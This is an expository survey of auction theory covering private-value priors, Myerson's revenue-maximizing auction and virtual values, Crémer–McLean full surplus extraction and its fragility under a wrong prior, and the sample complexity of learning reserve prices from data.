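# Auctions and the distribution of bidders' values: known priors, historical data and distribution shift

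## Private values, priors and the revenue-maximizing auction

An auction is a set of rules for selling an item to one of several possible buyers. The rules determine, based on the bids, who gets the item and how much each buyer pays. Economists judge these rules mainly by the seller's revenue and by welfare, which is highest when the item goes to whoever values it most. A seller can maximize welfare without knowing anything about the buyers in advance, but the rules that maximize revenue depend on how much the buyers are likely to be willing to pay.

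The standard model starts from a bidder's *value*, the most that bidder would pay for the item. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, gave two reasons why others may not know this value. They may not know the bidder's tastes, such as how much the bidder would enjoy looking at a painting, or the bidder may have information about the item that they lack, such as whether the painting is an old master or a copy. When values are purely *private*, only the first reason applies, and learning one bidder's value would not change what the item is worth to another.

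The seller does not know a bidder's value but has a probability distribution for it, called the *prior*. F(v) is the probability that the value is v or less, and f(v) is its density. The basic theory assumes that different bidders' values are independent, so that one carries no information about another (correlated values require different auctions). It also assumes that bidders care only about their average gain, where gain is the value of what they receive minus what they pay.

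### The second-price auction

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Economists also call it the Vickrey auction, after William Vickrey, who analyzed it in 1961. It is attractive because bidders gain nothing by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them.

If a bidder values the item at 70 and the highest rival bid is 50, any bid above 50 wins at a price of 50 and gains the bidder 20. An honest bid of 70 therefore does as well as any other, while a bid of 40 loses and gains nothing. If the highest rival bid is 90, an honest bid loses and gains nothing, while a bid of 100 wins at a price 20 above the item's value to the bidder. The bidder's own bid affects whether they win, but not the price they pay if they do. An honest bid therefore earns as much as the bidder could earn after seeing all the other bids, as the dissertation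 chapter *Mechanism Design* argues. The survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2020) adds that this result needs no assumption about the distribution of values.

In a first-price auction, by contrast, the winner pays their own bid, so bidders who bid their full value gain nothing even when they win. They therefore shade their bids, meaning they bid below their value, and accept a smaller chance of winning in return for a lower price. How far they shade depends on what their rivals are likely to bid, and so on the prior. For n bidders whose values are uniform on [0,1], meaning that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, Nedelec and colleagues derive an equilibrium in which everyone bids (n − 1)/n of their value, which is half with two bidders and nine-tenths with ten.

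### Where the prior enters the definitions

Four conditions describe what an auction offers an honest bidder. *Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility* (DSIC) and *Bayesian incentive compatibility* (BIC) concern incentives. The other two concern participation and are forms of *individual rationality* (IR), which can hold *ex post*, in every case that may arise, or *interim*, on average for a bidder who knows only their own value. In the table, u(b, w) is the gain of a bidder with true value v who reports b when the others report w, and E is the average over the others' values under the prior, assuming they report honestly.

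| Condition | Requirement | Role of the prior |
|---|---|---|
| DSIC | u(v, w) ≥ u(b, w) for every v, b and w | None |
| BIC | E[u(v, w)] ≥ E[u(b, w)] for every v and b | Sets the weights in the average |
| Ex post IR | u(v, w) ≥ 0 for every v and w | None |
| Interim IR | E[u(v, w)] ≥ 0 for every v | Sets the weights in the average |

A DSIC auction is BIC under any prior, because an inequality that holds in every case also holds on average. The converse is false. Suppose, for example, that a designer believes two bidders have values uniform on [0,1]. Each bidder reports a value, the higher report wins, and both bidders pay half the square of their own report. If the rival reports truthfully, a report of b wins with probability b, so a bidder with value v has an expected payoff of vb − b²/2. This payoff is highest at b = v, where it equals v²/2. Since v²/2 is never negative, the auction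 satisfies both BIC and interim IR under this prior.

It satisfies neither of the stronger conditions. A bidder with value 0.8 who faces a rival with value 0.9 pays 0.32 and gets nothing. That bidder would have done better by reporting slightly more than 0.9 and winning for about 0.405.

Now suppose the designer has the prior wrong, and the rival's value is really the higher of two uniform draws. A report of b wins with probability b², and the bidder expects b²(v − 1/2). A bidder with a value below 0.5 now loses on average by reporting honestly and should report 0, while a bidder with a value above 0.5 should report 1. The same rules therefore no longer guarantee that honest reporting is optimal or that honest bidders don't lose on average by taking part. As the *Mechanism Design* chapter explains, interim IR protects bidders on average only if their beliefs about the others match the common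 prior. In a second-price auction, honest bidding would still be optimal despite the same mistake.

The example is an all-pay auction, in which losers pay too, with the bidders' equilibrium strategy built into the rules. More generally, if bidders would follow equilibrium strategies in an auction, the seller can instead ask for their values and apply those strategies on their behalf, and honest reporting is then an equilibrium. This is the *revelation principle*. It lets a designer looking for the best auction consider only auctions in which honest reporting is an equilibrium.

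### Virtual values and Myerson's theorem

Roughgarden (2016), in *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions*, uses a single buyer to explain why maximizing revenue requires a prior. A price of zero maximizes welfare whatever the buyer's value v. The price that maximizes revenue is v itself, which the seller does not know, so the seller instead chooses the price with the highest expected revenue under a prior distribution F. The buyer pays a price of r when v is at least r, so expected revenue is r(1 − F(r)). If v is uniform on [0,1], this is r(1 − r), which is highest at r = 1/2, where it equals 1/4.

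With several bidders the choice of rules is vastly larger, and the tool that tames it is the *virtual value*:

φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v)

Bulow and Roberts (1989), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions*, showed that the virtual value φ(v) is the marginal revenue of elementary price theory. The probability of a sale, q = 1 − F(v), is treated as a quantity, and v is the price at which the seller sells that quantity. Revenue is v × q, and its derivative with respect to q is φ(v). Lowering the price slightly brings in a few more buyers, each paying about v, but those who would have bought at the higher price now pay less too. The fraction (1 − F(v))/f(v) is that loss per extra buyer. When it exceeds v, the virtual value is negative, and selling to a bidder with that value reduces the seller's revenue on average.

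Myerson's central step was to show that expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of the winner, provided that bidders do best by bidding truthfully and that those with the lowest possible value expect to gain nothing. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) gives a short derivation for auctions in which truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. Each bidder in effect faces a take-it-or-leave-it price o, which the other bids determine. The expected revenue from that bidder is o(1 − F(o)), which equals the integral of φ(x)f(x) over all values x above o, the values at which the bidder wins. Because values are independent, the other bids change the price but not the distribution of the bidder's value, so the seller can add up the expected revenue from each bidder.

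The best auction follows almost at once. Suppose the seller has no use for the item and each bidder's virtual value rises with their value. The seller then proceeds as follows:

1. Ask every bidder for their value and convert each report into a virtual value, using that bidder's own distribution.
2. Give the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or keep it if all of them are negative.
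3. Charge the winner the lowest value they could have reported and still won.

This is Myerson's theorem for one item and independent values. If all bidders share the same distribution, the highest bidder has the highest virtual value, and the procedure reduces to a second-price auction with a *reserve price*, the lowest price at which the seller will sell. The optimal reserve price r satisfies φ(r) = 0 and does not depend on the number of bidders.

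The optimal auction treats bidders differently when their values come from different distributions. In an example from Bulow and Roberts, bidder A's value is uniform between 0 and 10, and bidder B's is uniform between 10 and 30. An ordinary ascending auction always sells to B, at an average price of 5. A minimum bid of 15 raises expected revenue to 11.25. The optimal auction instead compares virtual values, which are 2v − 10 for A and 2v − 30 for B. If A reports 8 and B reports 17, their virtual values are 6 and 4, so A wins and pays 7, even though B values the item far more. This handicap discourages B from pretending to have a low value. The optimal auction earns about 12.08 on average.

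Honest reporting remains a dominant strategy because the winner's own report does not affect the price. Myerson maximized revenue over all auctions that satisfy BIC and interim IR, and the optimal auction also satisfies DSIC and ex post IR. With one item and independent values, a seller therefore loses no revenue by requiring the stronger conditions. Myerson also observed that the incentive and participation conditions still hold if the seller gets the densities wrong; the paper's warning of "garbage-in, garbage-out" applies to revenue.

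The recipe requires a *regular* prior, meaning one whose virtual values rise with values. Otherwise, a bidder could lose the item by raising their report, and so might gain by misreporting their value. Uniform and exponential distributions are regular. Roughgarden's standard example of an irregular distribution has two humps, for example many casual buyers near 10 and a few collectors near 100. Between the humps, f is close to zero, so the correction (1 − F)/f becomes very large and the virtual value falls sharply before rising again. Myerson handled such cases by *ironing*, which replaces the dip with a flat stretch on which the auction treats all values alike.

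A stricter condition is a *monotone hazard rate*, which means that f(v)/(1 − F(v)) never falls as v rises. This ratio, the hazard rate, is the rate at which buyers who are still willing to pay drop out as the price rises. If it never falls, the correction in the virtual value never grows, so the distribution is regular. The condition excludes heavy tails, which give a small chance of very large values. For example, the distribution F(v) = 1 − 1/v² for v ≥ 1 is regular because its virtual value, v/2, rises with v, but its hazard rate, 2/v, falls.

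### Two bidders with uniform values

Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Optimal Auctions*, work through the smallest interesting case, a second-price auction with reserve r and two bidders whose values are uniform on [0,1]. Three things can happen. With probability r² both values fall below the reserve and the seller earns nothing. With probability 2r(1 − r) exactly one clears it, and that bidder pays r. With probability (1 − r)² both clear it, and the winner pays the lower of the two values, which averages (1 + 2r)/3. Weighting each payment by its probability gives

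Revenue(r) = 1/3 + r² − (4/3)r³

The derivative, 2r − 4r², is zero at r = 1/2. Setting the virtual value, 2v − 1, to zero gives the same reserve price, 1/2.

| Reserve r | Chance of no sale | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.408 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.417 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.405 |
| 0.75 | 0.563 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.171 |

With the optimal reserve, the seller fails to sell a quarter of the time but still earns 25 percent more on average than without a reserve. By Myerson's theorem, no other auction earns more against these bidders. Changing only the payment rule would not raise revenue. The all-pay auction described earlier and a first-price auction without a reserve also earn 1/3 under the uniform prior. This follows from Myerson's *revenue equivalence*, which says that two auctions earn the same on average if they always give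 the item to the same bidder and leave the lowest-value bidders with the same expected gain.

The table also gives a first idea of how much revenue a seller loses by setting the reserve from a wrong prior. The revenue curve is flat near the optimum, so any reserve between 0.4 and 0.6 loses less than 3 percent of the best revenue. With larger errors, setting the reserve too high loses more than setting it too low. A reserve of 0.75 eliminates the entire gain from having a reserve, while 0.25 keeps half of it.

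### Three sources of a distribution

The oldest practice is to assume the value distribution F. Classical theory also assumes that the bidders' distributions are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. In practice, an assumed prior may come from expertise. Nedelec and colleagues note that specialists in wine and art auctions have a sense of the admissible price for a good bottle or an important work.

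A second possibility is to estimate F from samples of true values. A marketplace that runs truthful auctions all day, for buyers who each appear once or twice, collects a list of such values. The theory of learning auctions concerns how long that list must be. It also assumes that past and future values follow the same distribution, which Nedelec and colleagues call crucial.

Most real records are of a third kind, logged bids. A bid equals the bidder's value only if the auction rewarded honest bidding and the bidder was not thinking about later auctions. Suppose the two uniform bidders have been meeting in first-price auctions and bidding half their values, so that the logged bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. A seller who mistook these bids for values would compute an optimal reserve of 0.25. After switching to a second-price auction, the seller would earn 0.375 on average, when the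 best reserve would earn 0.417. To do better, the seller has to infer values from the shaded bids, which requires a theory of how bidders behave. Roughgarden describes how Ostrovsky and Schwarz did this for roughly half a million search keywords at Yahoo, whose advertising auction did not reward honest bids. They assumed that advertisers were playing a particular equilibrium and worked backwards from bids to values. Any error in that assumption leads to an error in the estimated F.

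In machine-learning papers on auctions, "training data" can mean values simulated from a known prior rather than data from real bidders. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, introduced RegretNet, a neural network that takes in bids and returns an allocation and payments. They trained it to earn revenue while keeping down ex post regret, a measure of what bidders could gain by lying. In their model, the auctioneer knows the distributions of bidders' values, and the training examples are random draws from them. *Neural Auctions Compromise Bidder Information* (2023) reports training a version of RegretNet on 640,000 sets of values, all simulated from the uniform distribution on [0,1]. The size of that sample affects how closely the network approximates the best auction for the uniform prior, which the researchers chose themselves.

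Guo and colleagues tested their method on 65 distributions, three of which they built from real eBay, Ethereum and electricity-market data. Even for those three, they trained the network on fresh draws from the fitted distribution.

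## Theory: auctions designed for a known distribution

When all bidders share one regular distribution, the seller needs only one number from the prior, the reserve price. The details of the distribution matter much more when bidders differ from one another, when the seller has several items, or when values are correlated. In each case, knowing the distribution exactly raises revenue. A mistake about it may only reduce revenue, or it may give bidders a reason to lie about their values or to stay away.

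### Bidders with different distributions

Suppose bidder A's value is uniform between 0 and 100 and bidder B's is uniform between 0 and 200. Myerson showed that the virtual value of a uniform bidder is twice the value minus the upper limit, which gives 2v − 100 for A and 2v − 200 for B. As in Bulow and Roberts's example, the optimal auction handicaps the stronger bidder. A faces a reserve of 50 and B a reserve of 100, and B must also outbid A by at least 50 to win. The bidder with the lower value wins one time in eight, and the item goes unsold a quarter of the time.

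This auction earns 64.6 on average. A second-price auction earns 41.7 without a reserve and 55.7 with the best single reserve, which is 75. Knowing each bidder's distribution thus lets the seller earn 16 percent more than by treating the two alike.

Now suppose the seller mixes up the two bidders. A faces a reserve of 100, which A's value never exceeds, while B can buy the item for 50. Expected revenue falls to 37.5, less than in a second-price auction with no reserve. Honest bidding is still optimal for both bidders, so the mistake lowers the seller's revenue without giving either bidder a reason to bid differently.

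### Several items

Selling two items is less simple, even with a single buyer, because the seller can earn more by bundling them than by selling them separately. Suppose the buyer values each item at 1 or 2, independently and with equal probability, and values the pair at the sum. Sold separately, each item earns 1 on average whether its price is 1 or 2, so the seller earns 2 on average. If the seller instead offers only the pair, at a price of 3, the buyer accepts three times in four and the seller earns 2.25 on average.

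Bundling helps here because a bidder's total value for the items varies less, relative to its size, than their value for each item. But a bundle can give an item to a bidder who doesn't value it most. If there is a second bidder whose values come from the same distribution, selling the two items separately earns more than selling them only as a pair. The best auction usually combines the two methods in a way that depends on the prior.

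A bidder for one item can misreport only one number, and the virtual value summarizes what the seller must give up to prevent this. With two items, a bidder who values each at 2 can understate either value or both, and the prior determines which lie constrains the seller most. Brustle, Cai and Daskalakis (2020), in *Multi-Item Mechanisms without Item-Independence*, doubt that the optimal multi-item auction has a simple description like Myerson's for one item.

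Several items also break the equivalence between DSIC and BIC auctions. Yao (2016), in *On Solutions for the Maximum Revenue Multi-item Auction*, found the exact optimum for two bidders and two items when all four values are independently 1 or 2 with equal probability:

| Auction | Expected revenue |
|---|---|
| Both items only as a bundle | 45/16 = 2.8125 |
| Each item separately | 3 |
| Best DSIC auction | 25/8 = 3.125 |
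| Best BIC auction | 51/16 = 3.1875 |

The gap between the last two is 2 percent. It arises in cases such as when both bidders value the first item at 1 and the second at 2. The DSIC auction then sells only the second item, for 2. The BIC auction charges each bidder 1.5 for a half share, or a 50 percent chance, of both items, so the seller collects 3. It does the same when both bidders value the first item at 2 and the second at 1.

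The extra sale makes it more tempting for a (2,2) bidder to understate a value. Against a (1,2) rival, a (2,2) bidder who claims to be (1,2) pays 1.5 for half of both items, which are worth 2 to that bidder, and so gains 1/2. Against a (2,1) rival, the same lie gains nothing. A DSIC auction has to remove the temptation against each rival separately, so it must give honest (2,2) bidders a discount of 1/2 against either rival, which uses up all the extra revenue. A BIC auction has to remove it only on average, so a discount of 1/4 is enough, and an honest (2,2) bidder pays 3.75 for the pair instead of 4. The seller earns 1 more in an eighth of cases and 1/4 less in a quarter of them, for a net gain of 1/16 on average.

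That discount makes the (2,2) bidder indifferent between honesty and lying only because (1,2) and (2,1) rivals are equally likely. If (1,2) rivals are even slightly more common, the (2,2) bidder gains by claiming to be (1,2). Even when the prior is right, the auction has a second equilibrium in which every (2,2) bidder claims to be (1,2), and the seller then earns 49/16, less than the DSIC auction guarantees. Still, an honest bidder never takes a loss in Yao's auction, so it is safe to participate.

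A 2 percent gain seems small for that risk, but the gap may be larger in other cases. Yao proved that, for two items whose values are independent and take the same two possible levels, the best BIC auction earns more than the best DSIC auction exactly when selling separately is not optimal. In the example, that is whenever the higher value is less than 3. Yao had already shown, in *An n-to-1 Bidder Reduction for Multi-item Auctions and its Applications* (2014), that if all values are independent, the best DSIC auction earns at least a constant fraction of the best BIC revenue. Brustle and colleagues use BIC auctions because they want nearly optimal revenue, not just a constant fraction of it. However, they call the BIC property fragile to errors in the distribution and can preserve it only approximately when the prior is inexact.

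### Correlated values

When bidders' values are correlated, a seller who knows the prior can earn far more and, under a mild condition, extract the full surplus. *Full surplus extraction* means that the item always goes to the bidder who values it most, while every bidder's expected gain is zero. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean proved this result in a 1985 paper on a monopolist facing buyers of unknown type and a 1988 paper on auctions, both described in *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019).

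*Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues, 2014) describes the auction as a second-price auction followed by a lottery. In the lottery, each bidder pays a fee, or receives a payment, that depends only on the other bidders' reports. A bidder cannot influence this amount, so honest reporting remains a dominant strategy. But the bidders' values are correlated, so the fee a bidder can expect depends on their own value. The seller sets the fees so that, for each possible value, the expected fee equals the bidder's expected gain from the second-price auction.

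Take two bidders with values of 1 or 2. Each matching pair has probability 1/3 and each mixed pair 1/6, so a bidder's rival has the same value with probability 2/3. A second-price auction earns 4/3, while the total surplus is 5/3. A bidder with value 2 gains 1 when the rival has value 1, which is 1/3 on average, and a bidder with value 1 gains nothing. Let x be the fee when the rival reports 2 and y the fee when the rival reports 1. The seller needs

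(2/3)x + (1/3)y = 1/3 for a bidder with value 2

(1/3)x + (2/3)y = 0 for a bidder with value 1

The solution is x = 2/3 and y = −1/3, so a bidder pays 2/3 if the rival reports 2 and receives 1/3 if the rival reports 1. The fees add 1/3 to average revenue, raising it to 5/3, the whole surplus.

In general, the seller can find such fees if the distributions of the others' values, one for each value the bidder might have, are linearly independent. If the bidders' values are independent, these distributions are all the same, so the two equations would have identical left sides but different right sides, and no fees could satisfy both.

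Suppose the seller uses these fees but the values are in fact independent, with 1 and 2 equally likely:

| True prior | Bidder's value | Gain in the second-price auction | Expected fee | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated, as assumed | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Correlated, as assumed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Independent | 1 | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |

Honest reporting is still a dominant strategy for anyone who takes part, but a bidder with value 1 now expects to lose 1/6 and so stays out. In Yao's two-item auction, by contrast, the wrong prior removed the incentive to report honestly but not the incentive to take part.

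Smaller errors matter too. If the rival has the same value with probability ρ, a bidder with value 1 gains ρ − 2/3 on average and a bidder with value 2 gains 4/3 − 2ρ. Both break even only at ρ = 2/3. If ρ is lower, the bidder with value 1 stays out, and if ρ is higher, the bidder with value 2 stays out.

The seller could guard against a modest error in ρ by paying each bidder a fixed 1/15 to take part. Both types would then participate for any ρ between 0.6 and 0.7, but revenue at ρ = 2/3 would fall from 1.667 to 1.533. A seller who instead always asks 2 of bidder B and lets bidder A buy at B's reported value, with A winning ties, earns 1.5 whatever the correlation, and that auction satisfies DSIC and ex post IR. Allowing for the error therefore gives up most of the extra revenue from the fees.

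Weak correlation makes the problem worse. At ρ = 0.51, full extraction is still possible in theory and would earn 1.745, whereas no auction can earn more than 1.5 at ρ = 0.5. But it requires very large fees. A bidder pays about 12.5 if the rival reports 2 and receives about 12 if the rival reports 1, for an item worth at most 2. If the values are actually independent (ρ = 0.5), the error of one percentage point in ρ costs a bidder with value 1 about a quarter of a unit on average.

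Myerson had already given an example of full extraction, with the same probabilities but values of 10 and 100. In that auction the winner pays their full reported value, and anyone who reports 10 must also accept a side-bet in which they pay 30 if the rival reports 100 and receive 15 if the rival reports 10. On average, an honest bidder breaks even on the bet, but a bidder who reports 10 when their value is 100 loses 15, which cancels the benefit of the lie. The auction therefore earns the whole surplus, which is 70 on average.

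Myerson noted that the argument assumes risk-neutral bidders and that this version has a second equilibrium, in which both bidders always report 10, though other versions avoid it. He also noted that the maximum revenue falls to 66⅔ if the seller is not allowed to pay bidders.

More data does not necessarily help a seller who is unsure of the prior. Fu and colleagues constructed two almost identical joint distributions, one slightly more likely to give bidder 1 the higher value and the other slightly more likely to give it to bidder 2. However many samples the seller has, they may be too few to tell the two apart reliably. A seller who knew the true distribution could extract the full surplus, earning revenue that grows without limit as the range of values widens. But an auction that bidders are willing to join under both distributions earns at most a fixed constant.

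Their remedy is for the seller to make the fee depend on the sample as well as on the rival's report, instead of using the sample to guess the distribution. For these two distributions, a single sample is enough to extract the full surplus under either one. With enough samples, the same guarantee holds for any finite list of candidate distributions that meet Crémer and McLean's condition, provided the true distribution is on the list.

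A seller can avoid the participation problem by requiring that no honest bidder ever lose money, but this makes the optimal auction hard to design. A higher report from one bidder changes the estimated distribution of the other bidders' values and can raise a rival's virtual value by more than the bidder's own. Ranking bidders by virtual value may then take the item away from someone who raises their bid, which removes the incentive to be honest. Guo and colleagues, who use neural networks to search for good auctions of this kind, note that even approximating the best deterministic one is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. A simpler auction, which Fu and colleagues credit to Amir Ronen, considers only the highest bidder and offers them the price that maximizes the seller's expected revenue given everyone else's reports. It earns at least half as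 much as the best auction in which honest bidders never lose money.

### When full extraction is possible

Economists have disagreed about whether full extraction is rare or typical. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) states the exact condition for it, *convex independence*, which requires that no type of bidder has beliefs about the others that are a weighted average of other types' beliefs. When the condition holds, the seller can design a bet for each type on which that type expects to break even and all other types expect to lose money. When it fails, no such bet exists for a type whose beliefs are an average of other types' beliefs, because its expected payoff from any bet is the same average of their expected payoffs.

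With a fixed, finite number of types, the condition holds *generically*, meaning for almost every prior, provided the other bidders' values can vary in enough ways. The paper attributes much of the force of Crémer and McLean's result to this fact. With infinitely many types, full extraction can fail, but *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* reports that McAfee and Reny (1992) found a similar condition under which the seller can leave every bidder with an arbitrarily small gain.

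*Elicitability* (Al-Najjar et al., 2025) lists later papers on whether full extraction is possible, beginning with Neeman (2004). Neeman objected that the standard model ties each value to a different belief about the other bidders. Suppose instead that one bidder has value 1 and another has value 2, but both think their rival has value 2 with probability 2/3. Any fee then has the same expected cost for both. A fee large enough to take the second bidder's whole gain would drive the first away, so the seller has to leave the second bidder some of that gain.

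Heifetz and Neeman (2006) argued that such cases are typical. They observed that a mixture of priors contains such a pair of types whenever one of its parts does, so almost all mixtures rule out full extraction. Chen and Xiong (2013) replied that the answer depends on the definition of "generic". Under a topological definition, which concerns whether priors that allow full extraction lie close to every other prior, full extraction is generic even when the number of types is not fixed.

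Neither side's result helps a seller who is unsure of the prior, because both concern how many priors would allow full extraction if the seller knew them exactly. Even when the condition holds, the fees may fail if the seller's prior is slightly wrong, as the example with ρ = 0.51 shows.

### Wilson's objection

Robert Wilson, who shared the 2020 Nobel prize in economics for work on auctions, raised a more basic objection in 1987. He argued that game theory would approximate reality only by repeatedly weakening its assumptions about what is common knowledge. In his Nobel lecture, *Strategic Analysis of Auctions* (2021), he applied the point to design, writing that an auction "must be robust against variations" and cannot depend on the common knowledge that exploratory models assume. Wilson had hoped to explain why traders so often use double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both submit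 prices, under rules that don't refer to the distribution of values. But he could prove such rules efficient only under disappointingly strong conditions.

Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust Mechanism Design*, made a similar complaint about the whole field and responded by studying richer types, which allow bidders' beliefs to vary more freely. McLean and Postlewaite (2023), in *Information Requirements for Mechanism Design*, extended the objection from what the seller must know, which is economists' usual concern, to what the bidders must know. In an auction without dominant strategies, each bidder needs a probability distribution over what the others will do. In a large auction, bidders may not even know how many rivals they have.

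A second-price auction removes this burden when values are private, but not when one bidder's information affects what the item is worth to another, as with estimates of the oil under a tract of land. McLean and Postlewaite acknowledge that their earlier auctions for such cases needed rewards tailored to the distribution of bidders' information.

Myerson's paper contains the natural defence of using a prior. No auction can secure the item's full value in all circumstances, so a seller has to choose among auctions that do well in different circumstances. This is an ordinary decision under uncertainty, so the seller should use their best assessment of the probabilities and check how much errors in it would change the result. Setting no reserve price involves a judgment about demand, just as setting one of 50 does.

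This defence works well for Myerson's own auction with independent private values, where bidders' behavior does not depend on whether the seller is right. It is weaker for full extraction, because bidders use their own beliefs to decide whether to take part. A seller who reasons carefully about uncertainty would account for the chance that bidders stay away, and so might well choose a more cautious auction. Zhou (2025) combines the two approaches by giving the designer probabilities for some features of the problem and leaving others open, including what the participants believe about one another. In one application, the seller knows only certain quantiles of a buyer's value distribution, such as the median. Zhou shows that a selling mechanism based on that knowledge is robustly optimal.

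## Theory: learning an auction from samples of true values

Suppose the seller does not know the prior but has a list of true values drawn from it, such as honest bids from past second-price auctions, and must use the list to choose an auction for new bidders. The *sample complexity* of this problem is the smallest number of values the seller needs for the chosen auction to earn, with high probability, at least a fraction 1 − ε of what a seller who knew the prior could earn. If ε = 0.05, that fraction is 95 percent.

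### One buyer

The obvious method, *empirical revenue maximization*, is to choose the price that would have earned the most on the recorded values. Suppose three past buyers had values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. At a price of 0.3, all three would have bought, and revenue averaged over all three would have been 0.3. At 0.6, two would have bought, for an average of 0.4, and at 0.9 only one, for an average of 0.3. The seller therefore charges 0.6. Only the recorded values need checking, because raising a price to the next recorded value loses no sales. If the values came from the uniform distribution on [0,1], a price of 0.6 earns 0.24 on average from a new buyer, or 96 percent of the best possible 0.25.

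The method can also go badly wrong when a single high sample determines the price. Suppose nine of ten past buyers had a value of 1 and the tenth had a value of 20. A price of 1 would have earned 1 per buyer and a price of 20 would have earned 2, so the seller charges 20. That is the better price if one buyer in ten has a value of 20. If only one in a hundred does, a price of 20 earns 0.2 per buyer on average, while a price of 1 earns 1. Yet ten samples still have almost a 10 percent chance of including such a buyer.

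More data does not always solve this problem. In *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization*, Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026) constructed a distribution on the values 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, where 4^k has probability proportional to 1/4^k. If that probability is (3/8)/4^k for k ≥ 1, a price of 1 earns 1 and every higher power of 4 earns 1/2. But a list of 4^k samples has about a 9 percent chance of containing at least two values of 4^k or more, in which case a price of 4^k seems to earn at least 2. This holds for every large k, so the seller keeps choosing prices that are too high, and these prices rise as the list grows.

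Guarded versions of the method limit the influence of a few very high values. The simplest considers only prices that at least a minimum fraction of the recorded buyers would have paid. If the seller requires two buyers out of ten, the price of 20 is excluded and the seller charges 1. The fraction is hard to choose. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Single-parameter Revenue Maximization* (Guo, Huang and Zhang, 2019) points out that the right choice depends on the class of distributions the seller has in mind, and that a choice suited to one class can make learning far slower in another. Hanneke and colleagues use two other guards. One caps the price at a level that rises slowly with the number of samples. The other favors low prices and accepts a higher one only if it outperforms every lower recorded value by a margin that shrinks as data accumulates.

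No method of choosing a price from a fixed number of samples works well for every distribution. In *The Sample Complexity of Revenue Maximization*, Cole and Roughgarden (2015) consider a buyer whose value is M² with probability 1/M and 0 otherwise. The best price, M², earns M on average. If M is 1,000, there is a 90 percent chance that 100 samples are all zeros, in which case the seller can only guess what to charge. Guarantees for a fixed number of samples therefore need an assumption that limits the distribution's tail, such as regularity, a monotone hazard rate or a known maximum value.

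### How many samples one buyer requires

For a regular prior, the seller needs about 1/ε³ samples. In the hard cases, only a fraction ε of buyers would pay any nearly optimal price. To estimate that fraction to within a relative error of ε, the seller needs about 1/ε² sampled buyers who would pay, which requires about 1/ε³ samples in total.

A monotone hazard rate makes the problem much easier, for two reasons. First, at least 1/e of buyers (about 37 percent) would pay the best price, so 1/ε² samples are enough to estimate its revenue. Second, revenue falls off quadratically on either side of the best sale probability, so the only serious candidates are prices whose sale probabilities differ by about √ε. Almost all buyers would make the same decision at any two of these prices, so comparing the prices on the same samples cancels most of the noise and reduces the number of samples needed to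 about 1/ε^1.5.

With ε = 0.1, the two formulas give 1,000 samples for a regular prior and about 32 for a monotone hazard rate. With ε = 0.01, they give 1,000,000 and 1,000. These figures leave out constant factors and the extra samples needed for greater confidence, so they are better for comparing problems than for planning data collection. *Query-Sample Tradeoffs for Revenue Maximization* (Jin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proved that both rates are exact up to constants, removing a logarithmic factor that had separated the best upper and lower bounds.

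The two shape conditions exclude some ordinary distributions. For example, raising every value below 1 to exactly 1 makes an exponential distribution irregular. *Beyond Regularity* (Feng and Jin, 2024) showed that weaker conditions are often enough. *Quasi-regular* distributions need only an average of virtual values, taken over all values up to v, to rise with v. *Quasi-MHR* distributions relax the hazard-rate condition in the same way. Jin, Tang and colleagues found that a quasi-regular prior still requires about 1/ε³ samples. Relaxing the hazard-rate condition raises the requirement from 1/ε^1.5 to 1/ε².

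They also studied a seller who can test prices on new buyers but sees only whether each one accepts. Such tests alone cannot guarantee a fixed percentage of the best revenue, because the seller does not know whether values are in cents or in millions. Once the seller has seen a single true value, which gives a good enough idea of the scale, about 1/ε³ tests are enough for a regular prior, the same as the number of samples needed without tests, and about 1/ε² are enough for a prior with a monotone hazard rate. Under either condition, a seller who collects a small fraction of the samples that would make tests unnecessary still needs a number of tests on the same order.

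All these bounds describe the worst distribution for each number of samples, which may differ from one number to the next. Hanneke and colleagues illustrate this with a buyer whose value is n³ with probability 1/n² and 1 otherwise. A seller with n samples will almost certainly see only ones and miss the best price, n³. But if the distribution stays fixed as the number of samples grows, the large value soon appears, and the expected loss eventually falls exponentially.

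They proved that the same happens for every distribution with finitely many values. More generally, if some finite price achieves the best revenue, a suitable method's loss falls almost as fast as 1/√n, compared with n^(−1/3) in the worst-case bound for regular priors. But the constants depend on the unknown distribution, so the seller knows that learning will eventually be fast but can't tell whether it already is.

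### Why unlike bidders require more data

When several bidders share one regular distribution, the seller again needs only a reserve price and can pool everyone's values to find it. The number of samples needed in this case depends only on ε. When bidders have different distributions, the seller must also decide how much to favor some bidders over others.

Cole and Roughgarden gave the seller m samples from each of n bidders and asked how large m must be. They proved that a number polynomial in n and 1/ε is both necessary and sufficient. Their method estimates each bidder's virtual values from that bidder's samples, leaves out the very highest samples and runs Myerson's auction with the estimates. For regular priors, it needs on the order of n¹⁰/ε⁷ samples, apart from logarithmic factors, which is about ten billion for two bidders and ε = 0.1. They also showed that any method needs at least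 about n/ε samples from each bidder, so the seller needs more data about each bidder as the number of bidders grows.

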